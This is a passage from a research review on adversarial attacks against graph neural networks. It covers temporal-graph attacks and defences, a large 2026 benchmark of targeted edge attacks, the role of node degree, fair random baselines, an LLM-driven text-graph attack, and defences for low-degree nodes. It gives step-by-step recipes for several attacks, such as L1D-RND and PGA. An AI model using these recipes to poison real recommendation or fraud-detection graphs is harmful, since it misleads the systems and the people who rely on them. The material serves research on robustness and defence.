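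Jeon and colleagues left testing HIA against defences to future work. The obvious candidate is T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues published with T-SPEAR. During training, it drops every edge that the model scores as too unlikely, with a threshold that rises as the model improves, and it penalises abrupt changes in a node's vector. On Wikipedia with T-SPEAR's fake edges, it raised TGN's MRR from 60.0% to 76.1%, close to its 80.5% on the clean graph. HIA inserts the kind of edge that this filter removes. However, the filter cannot restore deleted edges, and HIA's deletions alone lowered TGN's score on WIKI by almost 30 points.

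The filter can also make a model perform worse under attack. Pal and colleagues tested T-SHIELD against an attack that also deletes and inserts edges. With T-SHIELD, TGN scored only about 10% on Wikipedia, far below its score under attack without the defence. Only about 30% of the edges T-SHIELD dropped were fake. Pal and colleagues did not report how T-SHIELD performed on clean data in the same setup, so a badly tuned threshold could be the cause.

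No independent test of HIA, and no defence designed against it, seems to have appeared by December 2026. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Budi and Amagasa include it among the attacks they compare. Comparing results across papers cannot replace a direct test, because the same victim model's score falls by very different amounts in different setups. On MOOC, Pal and colleagues lowered TGN's score from 61.8% to 31.9% with random insertions alone, while HIA lowered it from the same clean score to 38.04% with the same 30% budget.

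## Does choosing nodes beat random choice in a fair test?

HIA's lead over random changes on Reddit was either 2 points or 19, depending on which random attack was used for comparison. Many published leads over "random" also depend on this choice. In the largest standardised comparison, by Ngo and colleagues, one edge chosen by an optimised attack made a GCN misclassify about 25% to 35% of target nodes, while one random edge change did so for 10% to 14%. A random attack that favours high-degree nodes beat a purely random one by about 5 points on average. The target node's degree mattered far more than either advantage.

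### What "random" can mean

The same attack can look excellent or useless depending on the baseline. As before, the model on the nine-node graph uses two rounds of averaging, and the attacker can lower features by 5 in total. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among the eight group members.

| Choice of perturbed nodes | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Even spread (5/9 at every node) | 0 |
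| One random node | 1.78 |
| A highest-degree node (d or e, by coin flip) | 2 |
| The highest-betweenness node (x) | 0 |

Lowering the feature of a, b, c or d causes four mistakes and lowering any other node's feature causes none, so a random choice among the nine nodes causes about 1.78 mistakes on average. Choosing by degree causes 12% more mistakes than that, while spreading the budget evenly causes none. The even spread fails only because the budget is small. With a budget of 9, it would lower every output by 1 and cause mistakes on all four left nodes.

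A random baseline for edge-changing attacks can pick edges from the whole graph, or pick nodes at random and then apply the same edge rule as the attack being tested. Only the second baseline isolates the choice of nodes. On the WIKI data, HIA did four times as much damage to TGN as random edge changes, but only 1.4 times as much as HIA's own edge rule applied to random nodes.

In a third design, the experimenter pairs each chosen node, such as one chosen by betweenness, with a random node of the same degree (number of edges) and changes both in the same way. Without this control, choosing by betweenness may appear to work only because the nodes it selects tend to have many edges. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues used it.

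Some attacks that draw edges at random, such as DICE, also use information about labels or communities.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

- The budget should be the same size and apply to the same part of the data. Jeon and colleagues' main comparison probably broke this rule, because of the baseline scores they seem to have reused.
- The random attack should have the same information as the attack under test. Ma and colleagues met this condition, and Xaviar and Ardakanian did not.
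- Access should cost the same, or the comparison should count the difference. An attack that picks hubs freely gets well-guarded accounts for the price of ordinary ones.
- The experimenter should tune the victim model as its owner would. Ngo and colleagues attacked both tuned models and models with fixed settings. Tuning changed the share of misled targets by 5 points on average, and in single tests by anything from 18.5 points down to 20.8 points up.
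- Every attack should face the same target nodes, and these should include nodes that are hard to mislead.
- Each attack needs enough repetitions, with different data splits and starting weights, for its lead to exceed the variation between runs.

Earlier tests often fell short on the last three points. According to Ngo and colleagues, Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on only one kind of GNN with fixed settings. The GOttack evaluation did not vary the data splits, and PR-BCD, an attack built for large graphs, was not compared with Nettack even on small ones.

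### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues trained 453,461 models, about 78% of them to tune the victims and surrogates. They used three homophilous citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), two heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes.

They ran seven attacks. Six of these, Nettack, GOttack, FGA, SGA, PGD and PR-BCD, plan their changes on a surrogate. GOttack considers fewer candidate edges than Nettack. FGA follows the gradient of the loss, and SGA does the same within a small neighbourhood of the target. PR-BCD is related to PGD but saves memory by working on random blocks of possible edges. The seventh, L1D-RND, is their own simple baseline.

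The researchers attacked four ordinary GNNs and nine models with defences. The ordinary GNNs were GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours. On all but the largest graph, the researchers used five splits of the data and three training runs per split. They gave each target a budget of one to five changes.

Each run used 50 targets that the model classified correctly: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the largest classification margin, the ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random. The usual practice, which goes back to Nettack, is to take ten high-margin nodes, ten low-margin nodes and 20 random ones. Since most nodes in a citation graph have few edges, that selection contains hardly any hubs. The 50-target selection contains far more hubs than a random sample would, so its averages don't estimate the risk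 to an ordinary node either.

The table gives the percentage of targets that each attack misled with one change made after training. GNNGuard is a defended model that gives little weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. The first row shows a purely random attack, which Ngo and colleagues ran as a control for their baseline.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GNNGuard |
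|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 4.7 | 33.7 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 23.5 | 4.0 | 34.3 | 3.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 35.9 | 3.1 |

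Against the plain GCN, the optimised attacks misled roughly two to three times as many targets as random changes did. Against GNNGuard, their advantage was at most 3 points on Cora, and the purely random attack was the most effective on Citeseer and Pubmed. Optimised attacks usually join dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard is designed to detect, and random changes do so less consistently. The differences against GNNGuard are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 2 to 5 points, and the results change with the budget. Over budgets of one to five, Nettack was the strongest attack on GNNGuard in nine of ten Citeseer tests.

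### How much the target's degree matters

High-degree targets were resistant to every attack. After poisoning, the attacks misled the four ordinary models on only 5% to 28% of these targets, averaged over the homophilous graphs. The next table gives this share at particular degrees when the changes were made after training, averaged over the same four models and the three strongest attacks.

| Degree of target | Cora | Citeseer |
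|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The decline is uneven. On Cora the rate rises from 0.29 at degree 9 to 0.47 at degree 12, but few nodes have these degrees, and the standard deviations are above 0.4.

The choice of targets therefore changes how strong an attack seems. Choosing targets partly by degree lowered attack success by 9.80% on average, apparently in percentage points, even though this selection also adds the ten lowest-degree nodes, which are easy to mislead. The drop was 15 points on Pubmed and about 7 on Cora and Citeseer. For PR-BCD against the GCN on Pubmed, with three changes per target, the drop was 26 points, which is as large as most of the gaps between attacks and random choice.

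Ngo and colleagues found the same pattern when attackers changed features instead of edges. The attacks succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree targets and 11.92% of high-degree ones. If the attacker changes the target's own features, a single GNN layer that averages over the target and its d neighbours gives those features a weight of 1/(d + 1), so more neighbours dilute that change too.

Whether hubs are "inherently" robust, as Ngo and colleagues suggest, depends on the attacker's budget. A target with 15 neighbours of its own class can require 17 added edges, which is impossible with a budget of five changes. When Mujkanovic and colleagues let the budget grow with degree, the difference between hubs and other targets disappeared. A hub is therefore hard to attack when every added edge counts against the budget, but it would be much easier for someone who controls the hub's account and can add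 links without limit.

### A random attack that prefers hubs

L1D-RND needs the edges and features of the graph, but no labels and no surrogate. For each change to a target:

1. Decide at random, with equal chances, whether to add or delete an edge.
2. To add one, draw a random sample of the nodes not yet linked to the target, and link the target to the node with the highest degree in the sample.
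3. To delete one, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours. Add up the absolute feature values of each sampled neighbour and of all the nodes linked to it, and delete the edge to the neighbour with the largest sum.

Sampling stops the attack from using the same hub every time, but the attack is still strongly biased towards hubs. A sample of 100 nodes has a 63% chance of including at least one of the top 1% by degree. The deletion rule seems to favour hubs as well. Where features are binary, as for words in a paper, the sum counts all the words in a neighbour's own neighbourhood, so a neighbour with many links tends to score high. The sum measures how large the features are, not how much they differ from the target's.

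In the nine-node graph, suppose x has the same feature as the left group, the target is a, and the attack samples two of the five nodes not linked to a. It then links a to e with probability 0.4, to f, g or h with probability 0.2 each, and never to x, which has the lowest degree. A random addition would link a to x a fifth of the time, which would do no harm in a one-layer model. Preferring high-degree nodes helps the attack here because the bridge node, x, happens to share the feature of the target's group.

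Ngo and colleagues compared L1D-RND with purely random changes on seven victim models. L1D-RND did better in 84% of the settings, by 5.15 points on average. The table breaks down the gain for changes made after training. Its last column averages over Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed and over budgets of one to five.

| Victim model | Random, Cora, five changes | L1D-RND, Cora, five changes | Average gain in points |
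|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.4 | 32.1 | 2.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 37.6 | 41.9 | 2.6 |
| GIN | 37.7 | 43.7 | 3.7 |
| PNA | 39.1 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| GCN with GARNET | 40.1 | 51.1 | 8.5 |
| GRAND | 45.5 | 72.0 | 14.5 |
| GNNGuard | 17.3 | 18.7 | −0.5 |

The gain is uneven across settings, which the overall average doesn't show. Nearly 40% of it comes from GRAND, a defence that randomly blanks out node features during training, spreads the remaining features over several steps of the graph, and trains the model to give consistent predictions. On GNNGuard, random changes won 23 of 30 comparisons. The gain on the GCN is hard to distinguish from noise. With five changes on Cora, it is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points even if all 15 runs are independent.

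The small gain on the GCN makes sense because its normalisation gives little weight to edges that lead to hubs. Models that sum neighbours' vectors may be more vulnerable, because a hub's vector is then a sum over many nodes and can outweigh the target's own. This would fit the larger gains on PNA and GIN, but Ngo and colleagues did not test the explanation.

The paper suggests that L1D-RND succeeds because it favours hubs and because defences are designed for gradient-based changes and handle simpler ones badly. It also tests one version that only adds edges and one that only deletes them. On PNA with Cora, both beat the random attack at every budget when the changes came after training. With five changes, the add-only version misled 53.6% of targets, the delete-only version 51.9%, and the full attack 53.1%. But the random attack mixes additions and deletions, so this comparison changes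 both the type of edge change and the choice of node. A version that adds edges to purely random nodes would separate the two. The GRAND results can't settle the matter because the add-only and delete-only rows are identical to the last decimal, which is probably a copying error.

### Last on ordinary models, often first on defended ones

L1D-RND ranked last of the seven attacks against undefended models on homophilous graphs, with an average rank of 6.27, and extra budget helped it less than the others. On the heterophilous graphs, its average rank was 2.33, behind only FGA. Nettack's average rank worsened from 1.64 on homophilous graphs to 5.48 on heterophilous ones.

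These reversals are very noisy. On Squirrel, L1D-RND misled the GCN on 24.9% of targets with one change made after training, and the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

On three defended models, L1D-RND caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 settings when the attacks came after training and in 18 of 45 when they came before. It came first in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND, so that defence probably accounts for most of these wins. Across the defended models on homophilous graphs, Nettack was still the best attack overall.

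L1D-RND is also fast. On Pubmed it attacked 50 targets with one change each in under 2 seconds, while Nettack took 7 minutes and PGD more than an hour. On OGB-arXiv, only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. With one change made after training, L1D-RND caused the GCN to misclassify 16% of targets on that dataset, compared with 23% for PR-BCD and 37% for SGA.

On GIN and GraphSAGE, tuning the victim model cut the share of targets that L1D-RND misled by 9 percentage points and worsened the method's average rank by 2.7 places. Tests on untuned models would have made simple hub targeting look much better.

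### An even budget against easy targets

If some targets need one new edge and others need seventeen, an attacker who wants to cause many mistakes should not give every target the same number of edges. Suppose ten nodes each need one edge, ten others each need three, and the budget is 20 edges. Giving every node one edge misleads the model on the first ten and wastes the other ten edges. Starting with the nodes that need only one edge uses ten edges, and nine more are enough to mislead the model on three of the others, for a total of 13 nodes.

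When the budget is too small to reach every node, an "even" attack amounts to picking the recipients at random without repeats.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, built an untargeted attack around this idea. They first attacked nodes one at a time and found that most needed only a few fake edges. They then tested how well degree, PageRank, eigenvector centrality, clustering coefficient and classification margin predict which nodes an attack will flip. Degree and margin were the best predictors in most cases, alone and as a pair. They left out betweenness because it takes too long to compute.

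Their attack, PGA, uses a surrogate GCN to choose and attack its targets:

1. Drop nodes with a very small margin, since the model has probably misclassified them already.
2. Drop nodes with a high degree or a large margin.
3. For each remaining target, consider new edges only to nodes that the model places in the target's second most likely class, and deletions only near the target.
4. Make the changes with the largest gradients, a few at a time, until the budget runs out.

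The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent after the attacks changed 5% of the edges, with no retraining. GreedyRBCD, a greedy method related to PR-BCD, was the strongest competing attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Random | 81.2 | 71.0 | 82.3 |
| DICE | 81.4 | 70.6 | 82.2 |
| GreedyRBCD | 68.9 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| PGA | 66.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 |

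On Cora, PGA did 19 times as much damage as random changes, while Structack did less than twice as much as random edges with the same relative budget. Much of that difference comes from the random baseline, and a ratio to random damage is not very informative when that damage is close to zero. Random changes lowered the accuracy of the GCN in the PGA test by only 0.8 points because it had trained on the clean graph. Hussain and colleagues trained theirs on the altered graph, and random edges lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points.

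PGA's lead of 1.7 to 4.6 points over GreedyRBCD is a better measure of what PGA gains by ignoring robust nodes, though GreedyRBCD doesn't spread its edges evenly. It has no explicit list of easy targets, but it adds edges where they affect the loss most. Although Zhu and colleagues describe earlier attacks as dividing the budget equally among nodes, they concede that GreedyRBCD's loss function already steers it towards some nodes.

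### Low-degree targets in graphs of text

In many graphs, each node has text, such as a paper's title. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to attack such graphs. For each target, their attack, BadGraph, retrieves the five nodes whose vectors are least similar to the target's. The language model chooses one of these nodes to link to the target and one existing neighbour to disconnect, then rewrites the target's text to resemble the new neighbour's.

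Chen and colleagues compared attack success on two sets of target nodes in a graph of Amazon products. The GNNs were clearly easier to mislead on the set with lower degrees. This supports Ngo and colleagues' result with a newer attack and a different kind of data, but the evidence is a single chart, and its caption calls the lower-degree set "medium-degree nodes".

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues directly tested choosing nodes by degree. They compared two baselines, a random edge attack and FLIP, which sorts the nodes by degree and changes edges from low-degree nodes to higher-degree ones. Both could make up to two changes per target. The tests covered three graphs and three ways of turning text into features. Averaged over the GNNs, FLIP left accuracy lower than the random attack in six of the nine combinations and higher in three. The gap never exceeded 1.8 points.

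The language model's choice of edges wasn't much better than random. Without the rewritten texts, BadGraph beat the random attack in seven of the nine combinations, by less than 5 points each time, and was almost 5 points worse on Cora with simple word-based features. Text matters even more when a language model makes the predictions. On Cora, changing only edges lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 71.9% to 67.0%, while changing only texts lowered it to 25.6%. For such a model, a target's degree is probably a poor guide to its vulnerability.

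### What defenders can do about low-degree nodes

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defenders protect low-degree nodes first instead of treating the whole graph alike. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, observed that existing defences also do worse on these nodes, and designed De2GNN for nodes with at most five edges:

1. Delete every edge whose end nodes have features less similar than some threshold.
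2. Train a surrogate GNN on the cleaned graph. If it is confident about the class of a low-degree node, link that node to the few nodes it most confidently puts in the same class.
3. Build a second graph that ignores the original edges and links each node to the nodes with the most similar features.
4. Train one GNN on each graph and let the model learn, for every node, how much weight to give each.

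They tested it on graphs to which Metattack had added 25% more edges. The table gives accuracy in percent over all test nodes and over low-degree ones. The Jaccard defence uses only the first step, and SVD-GCN keeps only a graph's strongest patterns.

| Model | Cora, all | Cora, low-degree | Citeseer, all | Citeseer, low-degree | Pubmed, all | Pubmed, low-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.7 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
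| SVD-GCN | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Jaccard | 72.3 | 71.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| De2GNN | 75.4 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

The gaps between the columns look small because low-degree nodes make up most of "all". If they are four-fifths of Cora's test nodes, the gap between low-degree nodes and the rest is 9 points for the GCN, with about 53% accuracy on the rest, and 2 points for De2GNN, with about 77%. On Pubmed the GCN did slightly better on low-degree nodes, so the bias doesn't appear on every dataset.

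De2GNN succeeds mainly because it deletes dissimilar edges, a step that ignores node degree. Without this step, its accuracy on low-degree nodes falls by 9 to 12 points. Without the step designed for low-degree nodes, which adds edges, that accuracy falls by 3.1 points on Cora, 1.6 on Citeseer and 2.2 on Pubmed.

The edges added by the defence could also create a new weakness, because every low-degree node assigned to a class is linked to the same few nodes. Cora has seven classes, so with three links per low-degree node, 21 nodes would receive all the new edges. If 1,500 low-degree nodes qualified, those 21 would gain an average of about 214 edges each. An attacker who changes node features could then target these hubs. Fang and colleagues tested the defence only against an attack that adds edges and does not take the defence into account.

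Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes also assumes homophily. On the heterophilous Chameleon graph, GNNGuard, which relies on a similar idea, removed every edge. No attack in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark could then affect it, but it also could no longer learn anything from the graph's edges.

### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the seven attacks ranks nodes by betweenness or uses communities. Only L1D-RND directly applies a centrality measure, degree, and the test has no control with matched degrees. Ngo and colleagues test only static graphs, which excludes HIA and the other attacks on temporal graphs. Each attack aims at one target at a time, so the results can't confirm or refute the finding that changing the features of high-degree nodes lowers accuracy over a whole graph. The results also don't reflect differences in how hard accounts are to seize.

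Adding betweenness would be easy on the small graphs but slow on the largest, OGB-arXiv, where the exact calculation takes about 200 billion steps. At the speed implied by Hussain and colleagues' run on Pubmed, that would take 51 days, but the benchmark allows only five days per attack.
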